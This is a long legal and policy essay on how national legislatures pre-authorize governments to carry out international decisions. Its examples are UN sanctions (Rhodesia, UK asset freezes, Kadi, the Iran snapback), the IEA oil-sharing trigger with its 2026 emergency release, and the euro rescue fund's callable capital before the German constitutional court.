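The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, during the genocide, and President Bill Clinton's order carrying it out took effect nine days later, late on 26 May. The order banned sales even under existing contracts and licenses. It also let the State and Commerce departments carry out any other arms embargo that the Council made mandatory, so later embargoes did not need a presidential order.

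Section 1 of the UK's *United Nations Act 1946* lets the government apply measures that the Council calls for under Article 41 by issuing an Order in Council, a form of legislation that ministers write and the monarch formally approves. The Order may contain whatever appears "necessary or expedient" to apply the measures effectively, including criminal penalties. Ministers must lay it before Parliament after making it, but neither House votes on it. Any money the government spends on applying the measures must still come from funds that Parliament provides.

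Members of Parliament gave up their vote willingly, according to the account of the debates in the UK Supreme Court's *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others* (2010). Viscount Swinton, speaking for the opposition, expected everyone in the House of Lords to support the bill because UN action had to be immediate to succeed. In 1999 a House of Commons committee wanted both Houses to approve each Order, after one on Sierra Leone had arguably gone further than the Council's resolution. The government refused, arguing that Britain would break its international obligations if either House rejected an Order. Parliament therefore had no regular occasion to examine how an Order affected people.

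### Congress lets in Rhodesian chrome

In 1965 the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. The Council ordered a trade embargo in December 1966, with the United States voting in favor. Three weeks later, President Lyndon Johnson used section 5 to make violations a crime.

Congress undid part of the embargo on Rhodesia in 1971. American steelmakers needed chrome ore, and during the embargo they had come to depend on the Soviet Union, which supplied 60 percent of the metallurgical grade in 1970. The Byrd Amendment barred the President from blocking imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. The Treasury then licensed Rhodesian imports, and companies began shipping.

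Charles Diggs, a member of Congress whom Rhodesia had refused to let in, sued to stop the imports, along with Rhodesian exiles, a writer whose book Rhodesia had banned, and others. In *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972), the D.C. Circuit accepted that some of the plaintiffs could sue, since the embargo was meant to help people in their position, but it dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had argued that Congress could escape a Council decision only by taking the country out of the United Nations, and the court found no evidence that membership carried this condition. It called the Byrd Amendment a "blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings" but held that Congress was entitled to pass it.

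Section 5 applies "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law," and the Byrd Amendment began with nearly the same phrase. The later statute prevailed, so even that wording could not protect the standing authorization from a later Congress. The Council reaffirmed the sanctions in February 1972, but this did not affect American imports. Only in March 1977 did Congress pass *An Act To amend the United Nations Participation Act of 1945* (1977) to stop the chrome trade again. Importers of steel products containing chromium then had to certify that none of the chromium was Rhodesian.

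The section 5 authority was still useful to the other countries in the embargo because it meant that inaction by Congress would not by itself break the United States' promise. To block compliance, Congress had to pass a new law, in public, knowing that it would put the country in breach.

### Frozen accounts in London

For decades the Council aimed its sanctions mainly at governments, but that changed with its campaign against the Taliban and al-Qaeda. From 1999 a committee of all the Council's members kept a list of people and groups whose assets every state had to freeze, adding or removing names only by consensus. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council also told states, in resolution 1373, to freeze the assets of anyone who committed or facilitated terrorism. The resolution named no one and left each state to identify the people concerned. Britain had an Order in force to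 implement it within two weeks.

By 2006 Britain had two sanctions Orders. Under the Terrorism Order, which carried out Resolution 1373, the Treasury could designate people if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that they were, or might be, involved in terrorism. The Al-Qaida Order automatically covered everyone on the UN committee's list. Designated people could not use their own money without a Treasury license, and anyone who gave them money or other resources without one committed a crime.

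In August 2007 the Treasury told three brothers from East London by letter that it suspected them of facilitating terrorism. It later gave some of its reasons but said the rest were too sensitive to disclose. The police had never arrested or charged any of the brothers with a terrorist offense. All three marriages broke down, and two of the brothers had disappeared by the time of the hearing.

Hani Youssef, an Egyptian living in London, was on the UN sanctions list at the request of a country that would not let Britain name it. His family lived on welfare benefits, which his wife could draw only under a Treasury license. For years she had to report every household purchase to the Treasury, including what her children bought. In 2009 the British government asked the UN committee to remove Youssef from the list. Some members were not ready to agree, so the Treasury kept his assets frozen even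 though the government thought he no longer belonged on the list.

On 27 January 2010, the UK Supreme Court ruled on whether ministers could use the general words of the 1946 Act to impose asset freezes. Nobody disputed that the Council could demand the freezes, and the judges thought Parliament could enact them. But British courts presume that general words do not authorize serious interference with basic rights, because members of Parliament may not notice what such words could later allow. To permit such interference, Parliament must do so expressly or by necessary implication and, in the words of an earlier judgment, "accept the political cost." American judges made a related demand for clear authority in the tariff ruling, but their concern was economic importance rather than individual rights.

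Lord Hope, who wrote the leading judgment, found no sign that Parliament had faced the issue in 1946. Speakers had discussed diplomatic and economic pressure on aggressive states, but none had mentioned coercive measures against a country's own citizens. He also objected that British ministers help to make the Council's resolutions and would then have had unlimited discretion over how to apply them at home. A government could therefore use the Council to gain a power it had never asked Parliament for.

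All seven judges struck down the Terrorism Order, because Resolution 1373 covered people who commit or support terrorist acts and the Treasury had extended the freeze to people it merely suspected. The Al-Qaida Order was a harder case, because it did exactly what the Council required. Six judges still struck down its central provision, because a person on the UN list could not have a court examine the reasons for the listing. Lord Hope thought that interference with property "so great, so overwhelming and so timeless" needed Parliament's express authority if there was no effective way to challenge it.

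The claimants could not win under the European Convention on Human Rights because the court followed an earlier ruling that obligations under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties. The judges relied instead on common-law rights, which that priority did not affect.

Lord Brown dissented on the Al-Qaida Order. He would have asked how specific the UN decision was and how severely the British measure interfered with rights. The Council had specified whose assets to freeze, and the 1946 Act let ministers carry out its decisions. He saw no political consequences for Parliament to accept, since Britain was bound to impose the freeze anyway. Lord Rodger answered that elected members should still knowingly decide whether to bring a system with such flaws into British law. Lord Brown's test limits what ministers can add to an international order, but it doesn't protect someone whom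 the international body has listed by mistake, and Youssef's case suggests this was a practical danger.

Lord Rodger also suggested, as a compromise, that ministers could use the 1946 Act even for measures this severe if the Order was short-lived and Parliament replaced it with a statute as soon as practicable. The Treasury considered this and decided against it.

### Parliament's emergency statute

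The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its ruling for several weeks. It conceded that a delay would not make the Orders lawful, but expected banks to keep the accounts frozen until the Orders were formally quashed. On 4 February the court refused by six votes to one. Lord Phillips wrote that the court should not help to "obfuscate the effect of its judgment." Lord Hope, now in the minority, would have allowed the delay because the money might otherwise disappear for good.

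The government introduced a bill the next day. The Commons passed it on 8 February, the Lords on 9 February, and it became law on 10 February. According to the explanatory notes to HM Treasury's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010), it treated the Terrorism Orders as valid until the end of the year. It also protected banks that had kept accounts frozen between the ruling of 4 February and the new law, without making anyone's actions in that period a crime. The sums were small, about £151,000 held by 33 people by the Treasury's count. A permanent statute received royal assent on 16 December, according to JUSTICE, a legal reform group that had intervened in the case. For people on the UN's own list, the government planned to enforce a European Union regulation that already applied in Britain.

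Parliament thus took three working days to pass the kind of bill that the 1946 Act was supposed to make unnecessary. Drafting a new sanctions regime would have taken longer, because this bill only had to revive rules that officials had already written and banks already followed. But Australia and New Zealand had both moved their terrorist asset freezes from regulations into statutes in 2002, about a year after Resolution 1373, and Britain had more than eight years to do the same. Parliament had also passed a statute on freezing orders in December 2001, which required both Houses to approve each order and made orders lapse after two years. The Treasury had preferred to use the 1946 Act, which imposed neither condition.

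### Kadi and the missing hearing

In October 2001 the UN committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, and Al Barakaat, a foundation in Sweden, as associates of Osama bin Laden. The European Union added them to the list attached to its own regulation. The regulation bound anyone who held their money, so a Swedish bank had to freeze an account without waiting for a Swedish law.

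Kadi and Al Barakaat asked the EU courts to annul the regulation. In 2005 the lower court decided that it could review a measure carrying out a Security Council resolution only against a few rules of international law that no state may override. Britain, France and the Netherlands thought even this review went too far. The European Court of Justice reversed the decision in *Yassin Abdullah Kadi and Al Barakaat International Foundation v Council and Commission* (2008). According to its press release, the judges were reviewing the EU's regulation and not the resolution behind it, and no international agreement could take away the protection of fundamental rights under the EU's founding treaty.

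The judges accepted that a freeze has to come as a surprise, so the authorities did not need to warn Kadi or hear him beforehand. But the authorities should have told him the grounds as soon as possible afterwards, so that he could answer them and go to court. Nearly seven years after the listing, the EU had still not told him the evidence against him. The court annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi and Al Barakaat. Unlike the British judges in their later ruling, it kept the freeze in place for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its procedure before the money could be moved. It added that the freeze might prove justified.

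Critics reply that such review weakens a system that depends on uniformity. If every court can set aside a UN listing, suspects can move their money to wherever judges are most sympathetic, and governments can no longer count on one another to enforce the list. The British Treasury's lawyer argued in Ahmed's case that states could not question a system set up to meet a global threat. The European judges answered that their ruling did not affect the resolution's primacy in international law. That is correct, but it doesn't help a member state much, because releasing the money would still breach the state's Charter obligations.

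The objection is weaker if the international body offers a fair procedure of its own. Advocate General Maduro, an adviser to the European court, thought that an independent tribunal at the United Nations might have freed the EU from providing review, but no such tribunal existed. The country that asked for a listing could sit on the committee that decided on it. As a Canadian judge put it in 2009, "The accuser is also the judge." In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to help the committee handle requests for removal. The UK Supreme Court welcomed this but did not regard it as a judicial remedy. The EU meanwhile listed Kadi again after sending him a summary of reasons. He was still fighting that decision in court when the UN committee removed him from its list in 2012.

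Neither court objected to an international decision triggering a freeze, or to officials freezing first and giving reasons afterwards. A standing authorization can therefore let officials apply an international order to private parties immediately. To withstand a challenge, the statute should clearly specify what officials may do and to whom. It should also give the people affected a prompt way to learn the reasons and contest them in court.

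Britain later wrote much of this into the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2018, which it passed to replace EU sanctions law once it left the Union. The Act expressly provides for asset freezes and for designating people the UN has named. Those people can ask the government to seek their removal from the UN list, and they can go to court if it refuses.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

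In September 2025, UN sanctions on Iran came back through a trigger that the Security Council had agreed on ten years earlier. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the EU. The Council lifted its sanctions in return, but Resolution 2231 included a mechanism known as snapback. Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was significantly failing to perform its commitments. The old sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Since any permanent member could veto that vote, a single permanent member in the deal could bring the sanctions back over the objections of all the others.

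France, Germany and Britain sent the notification on 28 August 2025, according to a statement in *Iran* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, but the Council voted it down, Yeni Şafak's *EU reimposes sanctions on Iran over nuclear activities* (2025) reports. The sanctions returned overnight on the weekend of 27 to 28 September.

The EU's member governments adopted six legal acts on Monday, 29 September, and four took effect the same day, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran*. One of the six, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1975 of 29 September 2025* (2025), amended a 2012 regulation on Iran, so officials had an existing text to work from. But the UN's trigger did not change EU law by itself. EU foreign policy decisions generally need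 unanimity, so one government could have held up the package. *Iran Regime*, from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, notes that the new measures did not apply retroactively to contracts signed before 30 September if those contracts complied with the nuclear deal. Clinton's order on Rwanda had made no such general exception.

Britain had also acted by that Monday, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025). It could use regulations already in place under the 2018 Act. Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran reinstated following triggering of JCPOA snapback by E3* reports that Britain and the EU both went beyond what the UN required. They needed their own powers for those extra measures. The UN's decision made little practical difference in the United States. President Trump had left the deal in 2018 and restored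 sanctions under national statutes, so American banks and firms were already avoiding Iran.

European governments thus turned an international trigger into binding rules for private firms in about a day and a half. They had advantages that another emergency might not offer. The 30-day wait gave them time to prepare the texts, and the governments that used the trigger wanted the sanctions. Russia and China did not want them and rejected the snapback as legally invalid. They could not veto the sanctions under the mechanism, but it had no way to make them enforce the measures.

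Council members had disputed the wording of the trigger once before. In August 2020 the United States tried to use the trigger, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant in the deal it had left. Nearly all the other members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

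## The oil-sharing agreement: a numerical trigger backed by standing law

The trigger for the UN sanctions on Iran was a complaint that Iran had broken its promises, so Council members could argue about who was entitled to complain. In 1974 sixteen industrial countries chose a numerical trigger. Arab oil producers had cut supplies to the West the previous winter, and governments had competed with their allies for the remaining cargoes. In the Agreement on an International Energy Program, the sixteen promised to cut consumption and share oil if their supplies fell by 7 percent, and they created the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run the system. The United States and Germany passed statutes that let their governments keep most of this promise without a new vote. IEA members have released emergency oil together six times, but they appear never to have activated the sharing system.

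### Who finds that 7 percent is missing

Each member must hold emergency reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports, up from the original 60, and keep a plan ready for reducing consumption. The rules below come from the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as amended in February 2022 and published on Likumi.lv, Latvia's official law database. Supply losses are measured as a percentage of average daily consumption over four recent quarters.

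| Loss of supply | What members owe | Votes needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The group loses at least 7 percent | Each cuts consumption by 7 percent, and members share the available oil | 23 of 30 countries, with 60 percent of the weighted votes |
| The group loses at least 12 percent | Each cuts consumption by 10 percent, and members share the available oil | 23 of 30 countries, with 60 percent of the weighted votes |
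| One member loses enough to reduce its consumption by more than 7 percent | That member absorbs the first 7 percent, and the others supply the rest | 27 of 30 countries |

The IEA's staff, the Secretariat, must make a finding when such a loss has occurred or "can reasonably be expected to occur." It consults oil companies first. A committee of senior national officials then has 48 hours to meet and check the data, and another 48 to report. The Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, then has 48 hours to meet and another 48 to decide. If the Board does nothing, the activation stands, and members have 15 days to carry it out. The measures begin no later than 23 days after the Secretariat reports its finding.

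Governments therefore vote only to stop the system, as with the snapback of sanctions on Iran. No permanent member has a veto, but the threshold for stopping is high. Each country has three general votes, and another 100 votes are divided by oil consumption, with 42 going to the United States. But because 23 countries must agree to stop a group-wide activation, any eight can keep it going, however small they are. If only one member is short of oil, it needs just three allies to keep the activation going.

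A member that thinks the Secretariat has overlooked a shortage can ask for a finding. If none comes within 72 hours, the member can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can activate the measures by an ordinary majority. The numerical trigger limits disagreement to how many barrels will be lost, and each government can check the figures. It still requires some judgment, because someone has to forecast a loss that hasn't happened yet.

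### What a member would owe

Suppose a group of countries normally uses 40 million barrels of oil a day and loses 4 million of them. This 10 percent loss requires every member to cut its consumption by 7 percent. The group may now consume 37.2 million barrels a day but has only 36 million. Members cover the remaining 1.2 million from their reserves, in proportion to the reserves each must hold.

For example, a member that normally consumes 1 million barrels a day and accounts for 3 percent of the group's required reserves may consume 930,000 barrels a day and must draw 36,000 of those from its reserves. The remaining 894,000 barrels, its "supply right," come from its own production and imports. If the disruption has reduced those to 850,000, the other members must supply it with 44,000 barrels a day. If it still has 950,000, it must supply them with 56,000. In both cases its consumers end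 up with 930,000. The shared oil is sold at a price that the agreement bases on comparable commercial sales.

Parliaments could thus see from the agreement fairly exactly what they were approving, at least for the early part of a crisis. The compulsory cut in consumption stops at 10 percent even if the group loses far more of its oil supply, and the reserves make up the difference. But once members have had to use half of their required reserves, the Board can order deeper cuts, and nobody in 1974 could say how deep those might be. The Board orders them by the same majority that could stop a group-wide activation, and its decisions bind countries that voted against them. A member that objects can leave the agreement, but only on twelve months' notice.

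### The American statute

The agreement requires each member to pass any legislation needed to carry it out. Congress did so in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of December 1975. Section 251 lets the President make rules that require oil companies to take whatever action is necessary to meet the country's obligations to share oil. Before a rule takes effect, the President must send it to Congress with a finding that the obligations require it, but Congress does not get a vote on it. The rule expires within 12 months.

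This is a fairly pure example of contingent legislation. Congress had the text of the agreement, including the percentages, when it passed the Act, and an American official has to issue the rule. The provision names the agreement and the companies it covers, so a company could hardly argue, as the importers did in the tariff case, that Congress never meant to grant the power. A separate section gives oil companies a defense against antitrust claims when they coordinate under the program, because sharing oil would require competitors to exchange information and divide cargoes.

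The Act also created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a store of government-owned crude oil in salt caverns near the Gulf Coast. The President can order a full emergency sale after finding that either a severe interruption in energy supply or American obligations under the international program require it. The first ground, which President George W. Bush used after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, does not depend on the IEA's trigger. The Energy Department can also lend oil to companies, which later return it with some extra.

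Congress was much less willing to consent in advance to consumption cuts. The 1975 Act required the President to prepare plans for saving energy and rationing gasoline, subject to congressional approval. In 1979 the House rejected President Jimmy Carter's rationing plan, and Congress has since repealed those provisions. The United States could probably still meet its obligation, because a member may use reserves above the required minimum in place of compulsory savings. Even so, American law provides a much firmer basis for moving oil than for restricting its use.

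The rest of the statute has not always been secure either. Congress originally gave these powers an expiry date, and in 2000 it let them lapse for several months before renewing them. Partners can't rely on an authorization that can lapse because Congress is occupied with other matters.

### Article 80(1) and the German statute

Article 80(1) of Germany's Basic Law governs statutes of this kind. It allows a statute to authorize the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments to issue ordinances, which are binding rules made without a parliamentary vote. The statute must fix the content, purpose and extent of the power, and each ordinance must cite its legal basis. The drafters had in mind the Weimar Republic, whose parliament repeatedly gave broad lawmaking powers to the government, and the last government to receive them was Hitler's. The Federal Constitutional Court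 asks, roughly, whether people can foresee from the statute when the government will use the power and what the resulting rules may contain.

The list of bodies that can be given the power to issue ordinances matters as much as the test. International agencies are not on it, so a finding by the IEA cannot amount to a German ordinance, and a German authority has to issue one.

The government sent its bill to the Bundestag in August 1974, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (1974), three months before the oil agreement. The finished Energy Security Act dates from 20 December, a month after it. Section 2 deals with the agreement by name. In the June 2023 version, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* (1974), the section meets the three requirements of Article 80(1) as follows:

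- **Purpose:** the government may issue ordinances to fulfill Germany's obligations under the 1974 agreement.
- **Content:** the ordinances may limit oil imports, compel exports and deliveries, and restrict who may buy or use oil, when, where and in what quantity. They may also restrict driving, for example by route or speed.
- **Extent:** they may go only as far as the obligations require, and only where market measures would fail, come too late or cost too much. They must interfere as little as possible with personal and economic freedom. The government could not issue any until parliament had approved the agreement by statute.

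Much of the precision comes from the percentages in the agreement. If the Governing Board ordered deeper cuts late in a crisis, the content of the ordinance carrying them out would be harder to foresee, and a challenge to that ordinance would be strongest.

Section 1 of the same Act covers purely national emergencies and has a vaguer trigger. The government may act if an immediate threat or disruption endangers vital energy needs. *Reichweite und Verfassungsmäßigkeit von § 30 Abs. 1 Energiesicherungsgesetz* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2022) explains that "vital" means more than bare survival, and that the government has discretion over what level of supply the economy and the public need. Here the international trigger gives the German government less freedom than the national one.

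The legislature could have required a Bundestag vote before anyone used the Energy Security Act. Article 80a of the Basic Law sets this requirement for some German emergency laws and makes them available mainly when the country faces an external military threat. *Handlungsspielräume von Bund und Ländern bei Energieversorgungskrisen* (2026), a Deutscher Bundestag research paper for members of parliament, notes that the Act borrowed from such laws but is not tied to Article 80a, because it deals with civil shortages.

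Parliament instead kept several controls for later. Once a disruption has begun, the government can issue an ordinance for up to six months without the Bundesrat's consent, but it needs that consent to extend it. The government can also write ordinances under section 1 before any crisis, but these apply only once it finds that one has begun. It must report that finding to the Bundestag, which has two months to demand that the finding be repealed. The Bundestag and Bundesrat together can demand an end to any section 1 ordinance at any time.

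As worded, that last power does not extend to ordinances under section 2, which end when the international obligation no longer requires them. The Bundestag and Bundesrat thus kept the right to recall Germany's own emergency measures but gave it up for those the agreement requires, where a recall would put Germany in breach. They could still change the statute. The Bundestag could not have made such a commitment for armed deployments, because the constitutional court does not let it give up its right to decide on them.

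The Bundesrat may have more influence over section 2 than this suggests. The six-month exemption applies only if Germany's own energy supply is in danger, and the agreement might require Germany to export oil while its supply was adequate. The government could argue that the exemption would still apply, since the Act counts oil needed for international obligations among the country's vital needs.

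Other members have similar laws. New Zealand's statute, as published on the Asia Pacific Energy Portal, lets the Governor-General proclaim a petroleum emergency if the country's obligations under the agreement appear to require emergency measures.

### Six releases outside the formal system

In 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted supplies, Sweden asked for help under the rule for a single member, but the IEA did not activate the sharing measures. Since then members have preferred coordinated releases, in which each government agrees to put some of its reserves on the market, with no compulsory cuts in consumption and no duty to ship oil to a particular country. The agreement lets the Governing Board adopt measures outside the formal system at any time, but only unanimously.

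Members first did this in January 1991, when they agreed on a plan six days before the American-led air campaign against Iraq and put it into effect the day the campaign began. Further releases followed in 2005, in 2011 and twice in 2022, when the two releases totaled 182.7 million barrels, a record at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The sixth release followed the outbreak of war with Iran on 28 February 2026. About 20 million barrels of oil a day had passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025, and exports through it soon fell to less than a tenth of their prewar level. The IEA's director called an extraordinary meeting for 10 March. The next day, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels over whatever period suited each country's circumstances (IEA 2026).

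Their pledges added up to 426 million barrels, according to a table published by the IEA (2026). The United States promised 172.2 million, Japan 79.8 million and Germany 19.5 million. Canada's 23.6 million came from higher production. About 119 million came from reducing the stocks that governments require companies to hold, so those governments could contribute without owning or selling any oil.

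The American share came from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, so the legal power came from the 1975 Act. Germany relied on section 12 of its law on petroleum stocks rather than on its separate Energy Security Act. Section 12 lets the economy ministry reduce the amount that the national stockholding association must keep. The ministry's ordinance, Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Energie's *Sechste Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2026), is dated 17 March, six days after the IEA's decision. It covered 400,000 metric tons of crude oil, 150,000 of diesel and 50,000 of jet fuel, which is roughly 4.4 million barrels in total and less than a quarter of Germany's pledge. It expired on 31 August. The ministry had used the same power on 4 March 2022, in Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz's *Fünfte Verordnung über die Freigabe von Vorräten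 des Erdölbevorratungsverbandes* (2022).

Austria involves its parliament each time but keeps the procedure short. For the first release of 2022, a committee of the lower house approved an ordinance on 11 March, and it took effect the next day, according to Parlament Österreich. The ordinance covered 387,000 barrels.

Governments began releasing oil quickly in 2026 but were slow to finish. Releases from government stocks averaged 2.5 million barrels a day in May and only 750,000 in July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Emergency reserve withdrawals slow*. More than 100 million barrels of the pledge had still not reached the market. Japan and Korea had found other supplies and slowed their releases, as the March agreement allowed. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reports that diesel prices then reached records in many countries, and that members agreed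 on 7 October to speed up releases and put diesel first. By 15 October members had released about 330 million barrels, with about 100 million to come, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). Some had released more than they promised.

### Is this the best model?

The argument for using the oil agreement as a model is that it avoids most of the constitutional problems of other emergency commitments. The trigger is numerical, so parliament rather than the agency decides what counts as an emergency. Legislators can calculate the limits of the early obligations. Private companies receive orders only from their own government, under a statute they can read beforehand and challenge in court. The American and German statutes would probably both survive such a challenge, although no court has had to rule on either in an actual activation.

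Critics can object that a commitment nobody has used is poor evidence of what governments will do. The 2026 crisis strengthens this objection. IEA members together consume somewhat more than 40 million barrels a day, so a loss of about 3 million would reach the 7 percent threshold. Japan and Korea together normally import at least that much from the Gulf. The disruption therefore probably met the test, at least for one of those countries. Under the agreement, the Secretariat "shall" make a finding when the test is met, but the IEA announced a voluntary release instead.

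There were practical reasons for this. A release took one day to agree, while the formal measures could take as many as 23 days to begin. Releasing oil is also much more popular than ordering people to use less and sending cargoes abroad. Governments did restrain demand in 2026, but each chose its own measures. By August, more than 115 countries had adopted energy-saving rules, price supports or other policies, according to an IEA official quoted by Winston (2026). The formal system also fits the oil market of 1974 better than today's. It calculates required reserves from net imports, so the United States, the largest contributor in 2026, is not required to hold any because it now exports more oil than it imports.

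None of this counts against the national statutes. The voluntary releases also depended on standing powers, and those powers worked. A German minister could act within six days, and an American president could open the reserve without asking Congress. It remains unproven whether governments would obey an automatic trigger when doing so hurt them. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee the means to act. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that a federal watchdog warned in October 2026 that the American reserve was aging, shrinking and without a target size.

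The looser method also gives partners less assurance. In March 2026 a single government could have blocked the release by voting against it, whereas stopping the formal system would take 23 governments. None did, because expensive oil was hurting nearly all of them. The formal system was designed for a crisis in which some members still have enough oil and would rather keep it, which would make unanimity much harder to get.

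## The euro rescue fund and parliaments' control of the budget

In 2012 the countries that use the euro committed part of their future budgets to a permanent rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to members that can no longer borrow at rates they can afford. If the fund is about to miss a payment to its creditors, it can demand billions of euros from its members, payable within seven days. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted this because the Bundestag had approved a maximum sum and votes on each rescue that could lead to such a demand. Estonia's parliament cannot veto a rescue in an emergency, but the country's supreme court upheld the arrangement by ten votes to nine.

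### Capital that members pay on demand

The ESM sells bonds to investors and lends the proceeds to members that agree to economic reforms. Investors accept low interest because the members' capital backs the bonds. Members paid in a small part of that capital over the first few years. The rest is callable capital, which they have promised to pay if the fund asks for it.

The original treaty set the fund's capital at 700 billion euros and its lending limit at 500 billion. Each member's share of the capital is based on its share in the capital of the European Central Bank (ECB), with a temporary discount for poorer countries. The table gives the original amounts for Germany, from the Federal Constitutional Court (2012), and for Estonia, from the Estonian Supreme Court's *Constitutional judgment 3-4-1-6-12* (2012).

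| Billions of euros | All members | Germany (27.1464%) | Estonia (0.1860%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid-in capital | 80 | 21.71712 | 0.1488 |
| Callable capital | 620 | 168.30768 | 1.1532 |
| Total | 700 | 190.0248 | 1.302 |

Four more countries have joined since then, most recently Bulgaria. Under the current treaty text (European Stability Mechanism, 2026), the capital is 714.6747 billion euros, of which 81.6771 billion is paid in. Germany now holds 26.5090 percent, or 189.4528 billion. Its maximum has fallen slightly because members whose discounts ended took over some of its shares. Estonia's discount ended twelve years after it adopted the euro, and its maximum rose by more than a third, to 1.7907 billion. Its parliament had approved the formula for that increase when it ratified the treaty.

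Article 9 provides three ways to call the unpaid capital. Members' votes on both boards are proportional to their shares.

| Provision | Who makes the call | When | Deadline | Can Germany stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(1) | The Board of Governors (finance ministers), unanimously | At any time | Set by the board | Yes |
| Article 9(2) | The Board of Directors, by simple majority | When losses have reduced the paid-in capital | Set by the board | No |
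| Article 9(3) | The Managing Director | When the fund might otherwise miss a payment to its creditors | Seven days after receipt | No |

The call under Article 9(3) is the clearest example of a funding trigger. The fund's chief executive makes it without asking any government, and members have promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to pay. A parliament would have only a week to debate the payment, and refusing it would break the treaty. The call should come late in a crisis, though, because the fund must first cover losses from its reserves and then from its paid-in capital.

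### If other members do not pay

A country in financial trouble may be unable to meet a call just when the fund most needs the money. Under Article 25(2), the fund then makes a larger call on all members. If the Managing Director calls 10 billion euros, Germany owes 2.71 billion under the original shares. If Italy and Spain do not pay, the remaining members hold 70.2 percent of the capital. If those members cover the gap in proportion to their shares, Germany pays 38.7 percent of the total, or 3.87 billion. Italy and Spain lose their votes until they settle their debts, and the other members then get the excess back.

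The additional 1.15 billion is well within what Germany promised. But if the fund called all 620 billion and Italy and Spain paid nothing, Germany would owe about 240 billion by the same calculation, far more than its 168 billion of callable capital. Article 8(5) seems to prevent this, since it limits each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its portion of the capital. Under that limit, Germany would pay at most 168 billion, and the fund would be about 185 billion short. However, the larger call under Article 25(2) is meant to ensure that the fund receives the whole amount it needs. The fund's creditors could have argued that this purpose overrode the limit, and complainants in Germany feared that a court might agree.

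### 2011: no blank cheques

The German case law on these questions began with earlier rescues. In May 2010, after investors lost confidence in Greece, the Bundestag authorized guarantees of up to 22.4 billion euros for loans to the Greek government. Two weeks later it authorized much larger guarantees for a temporary fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, which the ESM has since replaced. Several professors and Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, filed constitutional complaints. They relied on the right to vote, arguing that an election means little if the Bundestag has already given away the decisions that voters elect it to make.

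On 7 September 2011 the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) rejected the complaints but set limits for future rescues. The Bundestag keeps its overall budgetary responsibility even when governments manage a crisis together. It may not transfer this responsibility through imprecise authorizations or submit, even by statute, to a mechanism that could impose incalculable burdens without its prior consent. Germany may not join a permanent treaty mechanism that amounts to accepting liability for other states' free decisions, especially if the consequences are hard to calculate. The Bundestag must specifically approve every large aid measure, and it must have enough influence over how others use the money.

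These limits still allow the government to guarantee loans. Governments often do so, and the court saw no extraordinary danger in ordinary guarantees. It was worried about large guarantees that the government could give without the Bundestag's consent and that would fall due solely because of what other states did. Foreign governments would then have decided part of the budget, even though the Bundestag still passed it every year.

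The court accepted the guarantees of 2010, which totaled about 170 billion euros. It gave the legislature wide latitude to judge how likely Germany was to have to pay and whether the budget could bear it. The statute on the temporary fund required the government only to try to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving guarantees, but the court read this as a duty to obtain the committee's consent.

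### February 2012: a panel of nine

Requiring consent for every measure could slow rescues, so in October 2011 the Bundestag created a panel of nine members of the budget committee. The panel could exercise the Bundestag's rights in urgent or confidential decisions about the temporary fund, and the law presumed that many emergency measures were urgent or confidential. Two Social Democratic members of the Bundestag, Peter Danckert and Swen Schulz, sued because the panel excluded them from decisions about public money.

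The court largely agreed with them on 28 February 2012. All members of the Bundestag represent the people and have an equal right to take part in budget decisions. The Bundestag can leave some work to committees, but it needs weighty reasons to exclude about 610 of its 620 members from a decision altogether, and the court found that urgency did not justify such a small panel.

The judges made an exception for purchases of a country's existing bonds from investors. If traders learned that the fund planned to buy, prices would move before it could act, and even news that the Bundestag was meeting about it could reveal the plan. The legislature wrote this exception into the German statute on the ESM a few months later. The government must explain why even the fact that a debate is taking place has to stay secret.

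A small standing committee can give parliamentary consent quickly in an emergency. After this judgment, however, the Bundestag can use one for budget decisions only if the emergency requires secrecy as well as speed.

### September 2012: a cap that binds the other members

The Bundestag and the Bundesrat approved the ESM treaty on 29 June 2012, each by a two-thirds majority. Opponents immediately asked the court to stop the Federal President from signing the approval laws. They included the Left Party's parliamentary group and more than 11,700 citizens who had joined a single complaint.

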